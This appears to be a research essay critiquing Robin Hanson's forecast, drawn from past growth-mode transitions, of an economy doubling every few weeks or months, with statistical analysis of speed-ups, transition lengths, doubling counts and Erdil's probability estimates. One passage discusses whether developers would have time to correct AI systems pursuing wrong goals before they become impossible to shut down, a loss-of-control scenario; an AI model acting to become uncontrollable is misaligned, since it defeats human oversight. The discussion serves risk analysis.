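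The economist Bryan Caplan does not accept the forecast. He wrote on Econlib in 2016 that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it requires. Kling had already given the usual answer, that the growth of the last 50 years would have looked just as absurd to somebody in 1500. Hanson makes the same point in his paper, but admits that it is hard to see in much detail how an economy could grow so fast.

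The comparison with 1500 is a good reason not to dismiss a growth rate merely because it sounds ridiculous. But Caplan was asking for evidence for this particular rate, which the comparison does not provide. Many other rates would also have sounded ridiculous in 1500, and most never occurred.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern in their timing or speed. If they do, he considers Hanson's figure a reasonable best guess.

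A much smaller speed-up would still transform the economy. Coefficient Giving defines "explosive growth" as 30 percent a year, which means doubling every two to three years instead of the present 20 to 30. That is a speed-up of about 10 times, well below the earlier speed-ups of 60 and 250 times. The doubling time also lies between the one-year and four-year forecasts that the sum of exponentials gives when the 58-year term counts as a mode. Someone who expects growth this fast can therefore assume much less than Hanson does, since the next speed-up could be only a sixth as large as the one that came with industry.

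## How long the transitions took

Speed-up ratios give the growth rate after a transition, but not how long the transition would take. For that, Hanson relies on premise 3, that each past transition took less time than the old economy took to double. In IEEE Spectrum, he puts the transition to farming at "a few millennia" and the transition to industry at "a few centuries." If "a few" means three, the transition to farming took about 1 percent of a foraging doubling time, and the transition to industry took a third of a farming doubling time. Both are well under one doubling, consistent with the premise, but the share for industry is almost 30 times the share for farming.

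Erdil (2022), in a contest essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, estimates that the transition to farming took about 1,000 years and the transition to industry about 200. He rounds the old doubling times to 100,000 and 1,000 years, so the transitions took 1 percent and 20 percent of a doubling time. He also warns that the foraging era may have been only a tenth as long as people usually assume, in which case output doubled about every 10,000 years. The transition to farming would then have taken 10 percent of a doubling time, much closer to industry's 20 percent. Whether the two transitions look alike can therefore depend on the length of the foraging era, which is poorly known.

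### Where a transition starts and ends

A transition can be said to start when a new way of life first appears, when total growth first picks up, or somewhere in between. Hanson notes that farming populations seem to have grown exponentially for several millennia before about 5000 BC, when farming became the dominant mode. Counting from the visible rise in world growth, rather than from the first farms, leaves out most of those millennia, because there were at first too few farmers to affect the total.

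Records of the change to industry are much better, but its dates are also disputed. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin*, estimate that English productivity did not grow before 1600. In their working paper (2021), they estimate that it grew by 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. By this measure, 1600 is a good starting date for the transition.

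The transition seems to have started earlier when measured by total output. In *phase transitions and agi*, a discussion of Erdil's essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter cites estimates that the British economy grew by 0.6 percent a year between 1476 and 1781. At that rate it would have doubled about every 115 years, compared with more than 1,000 years in other farming societies. Some of this growth may have been recovery from the plague, but the commenter argues that it was fast even when measured from the population peak before the plague to the one after it.

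The end date is also unclear. Erdil guessed in that discussion that the British transition began in the first half of the seventeenth century and ended with the Napoleonic Wars in 1815. But British growth averaged only about 2 percent a year from 1781 to the early 1900s and passed 3 percent later in the twentieth century. If the transition ended when Britain reached its full modern growth rate, it lasted about three centuries rather than two. Erdil conceded that the figures favoured a smoother change than he had supposed.

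There is also a difference between one country and the world. Industry spread from Britain and the Netherlands to the rest of Europe and later to Japan, so world growth kept rising long after the first countries had industrialized. Erdil thinks this is why Hanson's preferred model puts the midpoint of the transition as late as 2020. The commenter replied that the spread of industry cannot be the whole explanation, because growth rose gradually within Britain too. (If growth accelerated continuously, as Roodman models it, both revolutions become "gentle undulations" on a single curve and have no real start or end.)

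### The same measure for both transitions

Hanson's CES model makes it possible to date both transitions by one rule. A transition can be measured as the time in which the new mode's weight in the economy's growth rate rises from 10 to 90 percent. For an old mode of size x and a new one of size y, that weight is

w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

where a is the CES power. The ratio y/x grows exponentially at the difference between the two growth rates, g_y − g_x. If the modes are equal in size at time t₀, then

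w(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(g_y − g_x)(t − t₀)))

This is a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The weight reaches 10 percent when a(g_y − g_x)(t − t₀) = −ln 9, and 90 percent when it equals +ln 9. The time between them is

D = 2 ln 9 / (a(g_y − g_x)) ≈ 4.39 / (a(g_y − g_x))

For farming, a is 2.4 and the growth rates differ by 0.076 percentage points a year, so the transition takes about 2,400 years, from roughly 6060 BC to 3650 BC. For industry, a is 0.094 and the rates differ by 10.9 points, so the transition takes about 430 years, from 1806 to 2234. The farming transition lasts 0.01 of the previous era's doubling time, and the industrial transition lasts 0.47. Relative to those doubling times, the change to industry therefore takes more than forty times as long as the change to farming.

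The choice of 10 and 90 percent is arbitrary. With 1 and 99 percent, the transitions take about 5,000 and 895 years, and the change to industry is only slightly shorter than the farming era's doubling time of 909 years. But any other pair of percentages changes both durations by the same factor, so the fortyfold gap stays the same.

A more serious problem is that half of the industrial transition, from 2020 to 2234, is still in the future. It depends on growth rising to 11 percent a year, the model's rate for industry at full strength, and world growth has not been trending toward that rate since 2000.

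The observed figures avoid this problem if we treat the late twentieth century's 15-year doubling time as the end point. The growth rate had risen a tenth of the way from the farming rate to that end point when world product was doubling about every 130 years, around the middle of the eighteenth century in De Long's series. It had risen nine tenths of the way by about 1950. The transition therefore took about 200 years, in line with Erdil's estimate, or 0.2 of a farming-era doubling time. Even so, that share is about twenty times the share for the transition to farming.

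### An earlier start for farming

Hanson later gave much earlier dates for the change to farming. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he has growth accelerating smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, when farming was near full speed, and he compares this to the acceleration from 1600 to 1900. With these dates, the two transitions look very similar when measured in doubling times of the earlier economy. The change to farming took 95,000 years, or about 0.4 of a foraging doubling, and the change to industry took 300 years, or about 0.3 of a farming doubling.

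However, Hanson presents the date of 100,000 years ago as a prediction of his theory, not as a measurement of growth. The theory assumes that the two transitions were about equally smooth. The similar shares follow from that assumption, so they cannot be evidence for it.

His evidence is archaeological. He quotes a report that hunters in South Africa made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan held many artifacts typical of much later sites. These finds are evidence against a sudden revolution in behaviour, but they are weak evidence about growth, since people can make better spears or settle in one place for a long time without their numbers growing faster.

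Hanson's population data cannot settle the matter either, because his series has no estimates between about 750,000 BC and 10,000 BC. Growth could have been steady for that whole period, or it could have sped up near the end.

His CES model implies a transition length that contradicts the dates in the later account. By that account, growth had been accelerating for almost 90,000 years by 10,000 BC, but in the model it was then only about 2 percent above the pure foraging rate (roughly 0.00032 percent a year, compared with 0.00031). The comparison with 1600 to 1900 does not support those dates either. In the model, industry's weight rose from about 1 to 23 percent over those three centuries, and farming's weight took about 1,700 years to rise by the same amount.

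The earlier start may still be right, since the model was fitted to almost no data from that period. But an earlier start is inconsistent with the sharp transition in the model's fit and the CES power of 2.4 that describes it.

### How regular the durations were

The broad claim that each transition took less than one doubling time of the old growth mode holds for all of these dates, unless the 95,000-year transition is combined with Erdil's short doubling time for foragers. That transition would then have lasted more than nine doublings.

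The broad claim is also less informative than it seems. The new growth rate is so much higher than the old one that the difference between them is nearly equal to the new rate. The formula for D then simplifies to

D / old doubling time ≈ 6.3 / (a × speed-up ratio)

When two modes simply add, with a CES power of a = 1, any speed-up of more than about six times makes the transition shorter than one doubling time of the old mode. A 60-fold speed-up makes it about a tenth of that doubling time. Premise 3 therefore follows almost automatically from premise 2, unless the CES power is very low, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence for the forecast.

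A forecast of the next transition's length needs the stronger claim that past transitions took similar shares of an old doubling. The CES model does not support this:

| Length of the transition | To farming | To industry | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| In years | 2,400 | 430 | 6 |
| In old doubling times | 0.01 | 0.47 | 44 |
| In new doubling times | 2.7 | 68 | 26 |

The durations of the two transitions were most similar when measured in years. Hanson measures them in doubling times of the old era, which makes them look less regular. There may be a good theoretical reason to use that unit, but these two durations are not evidence for it.

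### How long the next transition would take

An economy that doubles every 15 years would go through the next transition in the following times, if the transition took the same share of an old doubling as an earlier one did:

| Source of the durations | If it resembles the change to farming | If it resembles the change to industry |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE Spectrum, taking "a few" as three | 2 months | 5 years |
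| Metaculus essay | 2 months | 3 years |
| The same essay, with foragers doubling every 10,000 years | 18 months | 3 years |
| CES model, from 10 to 90 percent | 2 months | 7 years |
| *Testing My Growth Model* | 6 years | 5 years |

With the 20-year doubling time of the period since 2000, each figure would be a third longer.

During a seven-year transition, governments could hold elections and pass laws, and firms could retrain some of their workers. A two-month transition could end before statistical offices published growth figures for the quarter in which it began.

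Other readers of the same history expect a much slower change. *Big tech transitions are slow*, from the Roots of Progress newsletter, points out that agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, and guesses that a transition to an "intelligence age" will take decades. This guess extrapolates from durations measured in years rather than as shares of a doubling. If the next transition shortens by the same factor as the last, Erdil's 1,000 and 200 years would be followed by 40, and the CES model's 2,400 and 430 by about 76.

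Such a transition would last for several doublings of today's economy, so premise 3 would be false. It would still follow a trend in the same two cases, and two cases are too few to establish which trend to extend.

### Hanson's own scenarios

Hanson's scenarios range from a few years to about a decade. In his 2000 paper, he imagines a new mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks and joins the economy as gradually as industry did. He supposes that people first notice it in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 percent, for example from 5 percent a year to 5.3 percent. The year before, it would have raised the rate by less than 0.4 percent. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had between two million BC and 2040.

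In a similar scenario from the 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, the economy starts doubling every year within three years of a departure from normal fluctuations, and it may grow a million-fold within two more years. Hanson adds that a transition as rapid as the change to farming would be even more sudden. That June, in *Outside View of Singularity*, he estimated that the next transition would take "a few years at most".

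These scenarios assume the next transition will have the same CES power as the change to industry, not that it will take the same share of an old doubling. With that power, 0.094, and a new doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the new mode's weight rises from 10 to 90 percent in three years. With farming's power of 2.4, the same rise takes six weeks.

Starting from a 15-year doubling time, the slower version would go like this:

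| Time before the halfway point | Doubling time of the economy |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 12 years |
| 4 years | 8 years |
| 3 years | 3 years |
| 2 years | 10 months |
| 1 year | 12 weeks |
| Halfway point | 4.6 weeks |

Five years before the halfway point, growth is only one percentage point above normal. Few people would see that as the start of a new era, since the pandemic changed world growth by much more. A year later, growth is about 9 percent, which would be hard to dismiss. Two years after that, the economy is doubling in less than a year.

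Hanson's later estimates are longer. *Testing My Growth Model* has the change happening within five years. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he expects it to take "ten years or less". By 2023 his estimate was roughly a decade.

He does not explain there why the estimate grew, but he had also lowered his forecast of the new growth rate, and in the CES model a slower new mode takes longer to arrive. With industry's power of 0.094, a new mode that doubles every month takes almost six years to go from 10 to 90 percent. One that doubles every two months takes about 11 years, and one that doubles every three months takes 17, longer than the present economy takes to double. A decade is therefore a reasonable figure for an economy that ends up doubling every two months or so, provided the transition is as gradual as the last one.

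### Whether a decade would be enough time

Hanson made his 2023 estimate as part of an argument about AI safety. As quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he thinks a decade "seems plenty of time" for the ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal whether AI systems are pursuing the wrong goals, so developers could fix the faults while the economy was still changing. That reply traces the decade to the table of growth modes in his 2000 paper.

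That table gives very loose support for a decade. The historical claim is that transitions took less than one doubling, which limits how long the next one could last. The safety argument depends on a minimum length, and the change to farming suggests a minimum of about two months. Hanson turns an upper limit into a typical value when he moves from "ten years or less" to "roughly a decade". There are only two past durations, and they differ fortyfold in his preferred model, so the next transition could easily take well under ten years.

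Even if a transition took a decade, only part of that time would be useful. In the scenario in the table above, only about two years pass between the first clearly abnormal growth rate and the point where the economy doubles in ten months. A slower transition would allow more time, but its early part would still look like an ordinary boom. Erdil concludes from the past cases that people can see a transition coming less than half a doubling time ahead, which at present means less than ten years. He notes that in 1400 industry was not growing especially fast compared with anything else.

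The time an economy takes to speed up also differs from the time developers have to correct a dangerous system. The second period runs from the first sign of a serious fault to the point where people can no longer shut the system down or change it. World product doesn't measure either moment. If a system could become uncontrollable while it was still a small part of the economy, growth might look normal until it was too late to correct the system. In that case, even an accurate estimate of the length of the economic transition would be little help in predicting how much time was available for repairs.

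Hanson has a better argument for expecting enough time, which is that developers can test AI systems long before those systems speed up world growth. This argument does not depend on how long the transition takes. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where "GPT" stands for "general purpose technology", he writes that steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to have large effects because firms had to reorganize their work around them. He expects the same of AI, and suggests watching GDP growth and workforce participation for signs of a larger change.

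If he is right, people will have decades of experience with AI before a transition begins, even if the transition itself is short. That experience would help most if the early systems had the same faults as the later ones, and much less if the dangerous faults appeared only in systems capable enough to run most of the economy.

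## How much each era grew, and when the next transition would be due

The speed-up ratios and lengths of past transitions don't show when the next one is due, so Hanson needs premise 4, that each growth mode ended after world product had doubled a similar number of times.

In his CES model, world product doubled 8.9 times in the foraging era and 7.6 times under farming. These are increases of about 480-fold and 190-fold, although the foraging era lasted almost 300 times as long as the farming era. World product had doubled another 9.2 times under industry by 2000, and growth since then has added at least 1.3 doublings, for a total of about 10.5. The sum of exponentials gives 9.5 industrial doublings by 2000, close to the CES model's 9.2, if the 58-year term counts as part of industry.

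The number of doublings in an era depends on the size of the economy at its start and end, not on how long it lasted. If people foraged for only a tenth as long as historians usually assume, the speed-up to farming shrinks tenfold, but the number of doublings stays the same. In this respect, premise 4 has a firmer basis than premise 2.

The starting population is much less certain. Hanson's figure of 10,000 comes from genetic evidence of a bottleneck about two million years ago. Roodman objects that such evidence measures the breeding population that people today descend from, which may be far smaller than the number then alive. If ten times as many people were alive, the foraging era had 5.6 doublings rather than 8.9.

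Roodman also found a probable mistake in Hanson's other prehistoric figure, half a million people in about 750,000 BC. The figure comes from a 1984 calculation by Kenneth Weiss, but multiplying the inhabited area by the population density in that calculation gives 9.65 million. Weiss agreed that something was wrong. The density may be the faulty number, since 9.65 million is more than the population at the end of the era. Whichever number is wrong, the half-million figure is poor evidence that the forager population grew at a steady rate.

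Hanson suggests two reasons why growth might cause a transition. A new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Or a larger economy may make more attempts, and so be more likely to find a new mode. Both ideas predict that a transition depends on the size of the economy rather than on how much time has passed. Neither explains why the economy should grow by about the same factor, a few hundred, between transitions.

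### From doublings to dates

Hanson asked when industry would have grown as much as each earlier mode did, and he counted growth in different ways:

| What Hanson counted | If industry matches the 58-year term | If it matches farming | If it matches foraging | If it matches brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of world product, sum model | 1963 | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| Doublings of world product, CES model | – | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
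| Doublings of each term while it is the largest, CES model | – | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

(The sum model's dates for farming and foraging are hard to reproduce. They lie 34 years apart, but the two eras differ by only 1.2 doublings, which take 18 years at that model's industrial rate.)

The last row starts counting in 2020, when the fitted industrial mode overtakes farming. If industry then doubles 7.6 times, as farming did, at 6.3 years per doubling, it takes 48 years and ends in 2067. The row above counts all the growth that industry has added to world product, including growth before 2020. That growth is very large in the CES model because the transition is so gradual that world product doubles more than ten times before industry becomes the larger mode.

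So the same model, fitted to the same data, gives 1976 or 2067 depending on what is counted. The later date also relies on the 6.3-year doubling time. With the observed doubling time of 15 years, 7.6 doublings from 2020 would take until about 2134.

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gave only one date, "around 2075", for the case in which industry matches the 16 doublings of brain growth. He estimated that industry had doubled ten times by 2008, and six more doublings at 15 years each would take until 2098. His date is much closer to the CES model's 2072, so he probably took it from that model.

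The same premise limits how long the next mode would last. If the economy doubled every month, eight to sixteen doublings would take eight to sixteen months. In the blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson therefore expects the new mode to last only a year or so before something else changes. Even if the economy doubled every two years and the mode lasted for twenty doublings, more than any so far, it would end after forty years.

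Three of the dates in the table, 1963, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when Hanson published them in 2000, so they were not predictions that later failed. They do rule out a strict limit of nine doublings per mode. A looser pattern is still possible, since 10.5 doublings is not far from 7.6 and 8.9 and is well short of 16.

Hanson concludes from the count that the next transition is "already overdue". He repeats this in *Flexible Law Wins*, though he expects to wait up to a century or so for it. His conclusion assumes that the pattern is real. A skeptic could equally treat industry's extra doublings as evidence against the pattern.

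### Erdil's calculation

Ege Erdil's 2022 essay for Metaculus replaces the list of dates with a probability. He assumes the number of doublings in a mode follows an exponential distribution, so a mode has the same chance of ending in each doubling, however many it has already had. If the rate of ending is λ per doubling, the chance that a mode lasts more than d doublings is e^(−λd).

Nobody knows λ, so Erdil starts with a standard prior for an unknown rate, proportional to 1/λ, and updates it on three facts:

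- Foraging ended after 8.9 doublings, which contributes a factor of λe^(−8.9λ).
- Farming ended after 7.5 doublings, which contributes λe^(−7.5λ). (This figure is from the sum model and the foraging figure is from the CES model, but the mixture makes no practical difference.)
- Industry has lasted at least 10 doublings without ending, which contributes e^(−10λ).

Multiplying these together with the prior gives a distribution for λ proportional to λe^(−26.4λ), where 26.4 is the sum of the three counts. Averaging e^(−λx) over that distribution gives the chance that industry lasts at least x more doublings:

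P(at least x more) = (26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

For x = 2 this is 0.86, so the chance of a transition within two doublings is 14 percent. The chance is about 29 percent within five doublings, and the median wait is nearly eleven doublings. If the economy doubles every 20 years, two doublings take 40 years, five take 100 years, and the median wait is about 220 years.

Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which makes very long modes much more likely. (He applied it to the number of doublings plus one.) Under a Pareto distribution, the chance of ending falls as a mode goes on, so industry's survival through ten doublings is a reason to expect many more. The results depend heavily on this choice, and somewhat on the prior:

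| Assumption | Transition within 2 doublings | Within 5 doublings | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, Erdil's prior | 14% | 29% | 11 doublings |
| Exponential, all rates equally likely beforehand | 20% | 41% | 7 doublings |
| Exponential, with brain growth as a third past mode | 13% | 28% | 11 doublings |
| Pareto, Erdil's prior | 5% | 10% | about 175 doublings |

Erdil prefers the exponential version because the Pareto version gives too much weight to physically impossible growth. The number of doublings is a logarithm of how much the economy grows, so a long tail in that number means a far longer tail in the size of the economy. After 175 more doublings, world product would be more than 10^52 times its present size. The exponential version has a milder form of the same problem, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 57 more doublings.

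Using an exponential distribution means treating the similarity in premise 4, between 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, as luck. Two random draws from such a distribution would be that close only about one time in twelve. If modes tend to end after eight or nine doublings, the chance of an ending should rise as industry passes that number, and Erdil's 14 percent is too low. Two completed modes are too few to show whether the similarity is a rule or a coincidence.

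The chance might also rise if, as Hanson suggests, a larger economy produces more attempts at finding a new mode. The number of attempts should then grow with world product. An exponentially growing economy produces about as much during one doubling as in all the time before it, so each doubling would bring roughly as many attempts as all the earlier ones combined.

In the comments on Erdil's LessWrong essay *phase transitions and agi*, one reader called the choice of exponential waiting times "somewhat arbitrary" and noted that Hanson's dates also vary with the details of the model. Another asked how anyone could extrapolate from two transitions. Erdil agreed that the evidence was scant, but answered that a quantitative forecast needs some model and he knew of nothing better.

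### Evidence about AI in 2022 and since

Erdil meant the 14 percent as a starting point, to be combined with evidence about AI. If a transition came within the next hundred years or so, he thought there was a 65 percent chance it would come from AI, the only technology he could see growing fast enough to take over the economy. To him, the evidence about AI alone seemed to fit a transition two to five doublings away.

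But Erdil did not think the evidence was strong enough to outweigh the historical record. Raising the probability of a transition within two doublings from 14 percent to 50 percent would take evidence about six times as likely to appear if a transition were that close as if it were further off. In 2022 he judged that the evidence came "nowhere close" to this. Most forecasts of early transformative AI assumed that a model as large as a human brain, trained for long enough, would perform as well as people do, and that this would quickly transform the world economy. Erdil thought both steps were too uncertain to raise the probability much. He therefore called a forecast that gave even odds of transformative AI by 2055 "extremely optimistic".

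However, two independent pieces of evidence, each two and a half times as likely under an early transition as otherwise, would be enough to overcome a factor of six. One LessWrong commenter argued that observations of AI itself should easily outweigh a prior based on so few transitions, and thought such observations already existed.

Erdil's own estimates have since become much shorter. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all work that people can do remotely, and a 30 percent chance that it happens within ten. He bases this mainly on the AI industry's revenue and computing power, and does not count doublings of world product. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past rate, it would equal the world's wages for work that can be done remotely in seven or eight years, but he expects its growth to slow.

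He also thinks it quite plausible that broad automation will lead to explosive growth. Twenty years is about one doubling, and his 2022 formula gives only a 7 percent chance of a transition that soon. If a transition followed soon after the automation of remote work, raising that chance to even odds would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 13, twice the factor he had thought far out of reach three years earlier.

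Other forecasts have moved earlier since then. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moves from late 2029 to mid 2028. This is a system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares repeated forecasts by prominent AI researchers and forecasters. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, but several of them had moved later during 2025, so opinion can shift by years within months. These forecasts are about what AI can do, and faster growth in the world economy might come considerably later.

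World output does not yet show a new growth mode. But Erdil estimates that a transition becomes visible less than half a doubling before it happens, so ordinary growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against a transition in the late 2030s or the 2040s.

### Why the date is less certain than the speed

Hanson's test on data up to 1900 recovered industry's doubling time almost exactly but put its crossover 40 years too late. The forecast of the next transition is also less reliable about timing than about speed. All the past speed-ups imply a new economy that doubles in weeks or months, and any of these rates would transform the world. By contrast, each extra doubling in the present mode delays the transition by 15 to 20 years. The forecast date shifts by more than eight doublings, or well over a century, depending on whether the present mode is assumed to grow as much as farming did or as much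 as brains did.

Counting doublings would have predicted the end of the farming era fairly well, if the error is measured in doublings. Someone who knew that foraging had lasted 8.9 doublings, and that the farming economy doubled every 909 years, would have expected farming to last until about AD 3200. Growth had clearly left the farming rate by 1800, so the forecast would have been wrong by about a doubling and a half, which at today's pace is only 25 or 30 years. But industry has already gone through more doublings than either foraging or farming did, so the count no longer gives even an approximate end date unless one accepts brain growth as a comparable era.

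A count of doublings also gives a date only if the economy keeps doubling, which Hanson now doubts. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* he calculates that world output has doubled every 24 years since 1980, and expects falling fertility to make the population peak in about thirty years. He assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the economy, so it would fade as the economy shrank. Before innovation pauses, the world would see about as much more of it as 60 to 90 years at the current pace would produce, or two and a half to four doublings.

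If these count as ordinary doublings, Erdil's formula gives a roughly 16 to 24 percent chance of a transition before the pause. Hanson thinks cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing, but that achieving it in time would be "quite a challenge". In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he says that by default he expects an economic decline lasting several centuries. World product could then stay near its eleventh or twelfth industrial doubling for hundreds of years, and it would be impossible to date a transition due at the sixteenth.

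## How uncertain a forecast from two or three ratios is

The forecast of how fast the next growth mode would be is based on only two past speed-ups, with ratios of 250 and 60. From a doubling time of 15 years, those ratios give new doubling times of three weeks and three months. The next doubling time could easily be shorter than three weeks or longer than three months, even if all of Hanson's premises hold and the next ratio therefore comes from the same distribution as the past two.

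If three ratios are independent draws from one distribution, whatever its shape, each is equally likely to be the middle one. The next ratio is therefore equally likely to fall below 60, between 60 and 250, or above 250. Even someone who accepts the whole argument should give "three weeks to three months" only a one-in-three chance of being right.

With three past ratios, the next has an even chance of falling within their range. So even if all three of Hanson's ratios are sound, the next doubling time has only an even chance of falling within the 1.3 to 2.3 weeks that he calls remarkably precise.

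### A prediction interval from two ratios

A prediction interval is the range in which the next observation should fall with a stated probability, given the observations so far. A probability higher than one third requires some assumption about the shape of the distribution. For ratios, a common assumption is that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so a ratio twice the typical size is as likely as one half the typical size. The interval for the logarithm of the next ratio is then

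m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where m is the mean of the past logarithms, s is their standard deviation and n is how many there are. The square root allows for two errors at once, since the next ratio will differ from the true mean and the estimated mean is itself a little off. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which statisticians use in place of the ordinary bell curve when they have to estimate the spread from a small sample.

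For the two observed ratios, the steps are:

- The natural logarithms of 60 and 250 are 4.09 and 5.52.
- Their mean is 4.81, which corresponds to a ratio of about 122.
- Their standard deviation is (5.52 − 4.09) / √2 = 1.01.
- Multiplying by √1.5 gives 1.24.

For a 50 percent interval from two observations, t is exactly 1. The interval for the logarithm of the next ratio is therefore 4.81 ± 1.24, which corresponds to a ratio between 36 and 420. Dividing 15 years by these ratios gives a doubling time between 13 days and five months.

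| Probability | t | Next speed-up ratio | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 36 to 420 | 13 days to 5 months |
| 80% | 3.08 | 2.7 to 5,500 | 1 day to 5.5 years |
| 95% | 12.7 | 0.00002 to 800 million | half a second to 800,000 years |

The 95 percent interval is too wide to be useful as a forecast. At one end the economy doubles in under a second, and at the other it grows more slowly than it did when people were foragers. The two ratios don't exclude either end. We can exclude the fast end because of physics, and the slow end because we are forecasting a growth mode that is faster by definition.

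Most of the interval's width comes from not knowing how much speed-ups vary. If we knew that the true standard deviation was 1.01, the multiplier for 95 percent would be 1.96, and the interval would run from four days to about 17 months. But two speed-ups give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, because they can be close together or far apart by luck, and the large values of t allow for this. Erdil notes in an essay for Metaculus that two is the minimum number of cases needed to get any sense of the variation.

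### Why the fitted ratios look so precise

The same calculation gives a much narrower forecast with the three ratios from Hanson's CES model, which are 152, 246 and 144. Their logarithms have a mean of 5.17 and a standard deviation of 0.30. With three observations, t is 4.30, which gives a 95 percent interval of 40 to 760 for the next ratio. Dividing 6.3 years by these ratios gives a doubling time between three days and eight weeks.

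That would be an impressive forecast, but it needs both the brain-size figure and the fitted growth rates:

| Past ratios | 50% interval | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed: 250, 60 | 13 days to 5 months | 1 day to 5.5 years | half a second to 800,000 years |
| Observed, with brain growth: 136, 250, 60 | 3 weeks to 3 months | 9 days to 7 months | 30 hours to 4 years |
| Fitted: 246, 144 | 8 to 19 days | 3 days to 7 weeks | 49 minutes to 12 years |
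| Fitted, with brain growth: 152, 246, 144 | 10 to 17 days | 7 to 25 days | 3 days to 8 weeks |

Adding brain growth barely moves the centre of the forecast, but it greatly narrows the 95 percent interval. This is mainly because having a third number cuts the multiplier from 12.7 to 4.30, and the number's exact value matters much less. If Hanson had used the growth of animals' body mass instead of brain growth, the interval would still have been about a day and a half to ten weeks. So the apparent precision depends on treating the evolution of large brains as the same kind of event as the rise of farming and industry.

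The fitted growth rates also narrow the forecast by putting industry's speed-up at 144 rather than 60, which is closer to the other two ratios. But the figure of 144 assumes faster growth than the world has ever reached. The similarity of the three ratios is therefore partly between one taken from a fossil trend and one that depends on extrapolation.

Hanson's March 2000 draft shows how much such precision can depend on a single ratio. Its CES model had two foraging modes, with doubling times of 1.37 million and 130,000 years. Growth sped up by factors of about 10, 143 and 144 from one mode to the next. Putting all three ratios into the formula gives a 95 percent interval from half an hour to 190 years. If we leave out the first ratio because hardly anyone knows how fast the population grew a million years ago, the interval shrinks to 15 to 17 days.

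Both results come from one model fitted to one set of data. The formula measures only how much the numbers differ from one another and doesn't account for the chance that two of them agree by accident. Three similar ratios appeared only in Hanson's April revision, after he had replaced the old population figures and added brain growth. In March he had called his data "questionable" and his model "vastly oversimplified".

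### Other figures for the same eras

All these intervals treat the past doubling times as exact, but researchers use quite different figures for the same eras. Each change below produces its own forecast. The calculations start from a world economy that doubles every 15 years, except where that number is changed.

| What changes | Speed-up ratio | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (foraging to farming) | 250 | 3 weeks |
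| Nothing (farming to industry) | 60 | 3 months |
| Foraging began with 100,000 people, not 10,000 | 390 | 2 weeks |
| Foraging lasted a tenth as long, in Hanson's figures | 25 | 7 months |
| Foraging lasted a tenth as long, in Erdil's round figures | 11 | 16 months |
| Genetic estimate of the speed-up with farming | 5 | 3 years |
| Forager growth measured over several millennia | 2 | 8 years |
| Industry without De Long's allowance for new goods | 50 | 4 months |
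| Industry at the world's present growth rate | 40 | 7 months |
| Britain before and after 1781 | 3 | 4 to 5 years |

The shorter foraging era appears twice because Erdil rounds its doubling time to 10,000 years, while a tenth of Hanson's fitted figure is 22,400 years. Erdil offers his figures only as orders of magnitude, but here the rounding more than doubles the forecast doubling time.

Two rows concern the industrial era. Without the allowance for new goods, world product doubled about every 18 years in the late twentieth century. Newberry (2023) reviewed the long-run datasets in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* and considered this version of De Long's series the most accurate. At the 3.1 percent growth that the IMF forecasts for 2026, output doubles about every 23 years, which gives a ratio of about 40. The industrial ratio changes fairly little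 with these choices, but the forecast rises from three months to seven.

Britain's threefold speed-up comes from comparing growth of 2 percent a year after 1781 with 0.6 percent before. But the earlier rate was already far above the norm for farming economies, so the comparison leaves out the early part of the transition. Comparing Britain's later growth with that of a farming economy that doubled every 1,000 years gives a ratio of nearly 30. The threefold figure mainly shows that the ratio depends on where one places the boundary between the eras.

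If foraging was short and the present growth rate is also the right one for industry, the two past ratios are 11 and 40. The 50 percent interval then runs from about four months to three years, with its centre at about 13 months. The usual figures give an interval of 13 days to five months, with its centre at about six weeks. Uncertainty about the past data therefore adds to the uncertainty that the prediction interval measures.

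The formula also assumes that the two ratios are independent draws, but they share an input. Farming's doubling time is the divisor in one and the dividend in the other, so any error in it raises one ratio and lowers the other. De Long mentions an estimate by Blaxter that puts the population around 5000 BC at eight times what other authorities give. If Blaxter was right, the population doubled about every 1,900 years between then and 1500, rather than every 1,000. The speed-ups become 132 for farming and 127 for industry, and the 95 percent interval shrinks to about one to two months, which makes the forecast look far more certain even though the population estimates differ eightfold.

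### How little anyone knows about early growth

De Long took his population estimates from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to trace Kremer's estimates to their source. As far as he could tell, all the estimates for dates between 10,000 BC and 400 BC go back to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier.

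Hanson's fit depends heavily on that paragraph. De Long's table has eleven dates in the period, over which the population rises from 4 million to 123 million, almost five of the farming era's seven or so doublings. The curve that Hanson fitted through those eleven points may therefore mostly describe how one writer imagined the period.

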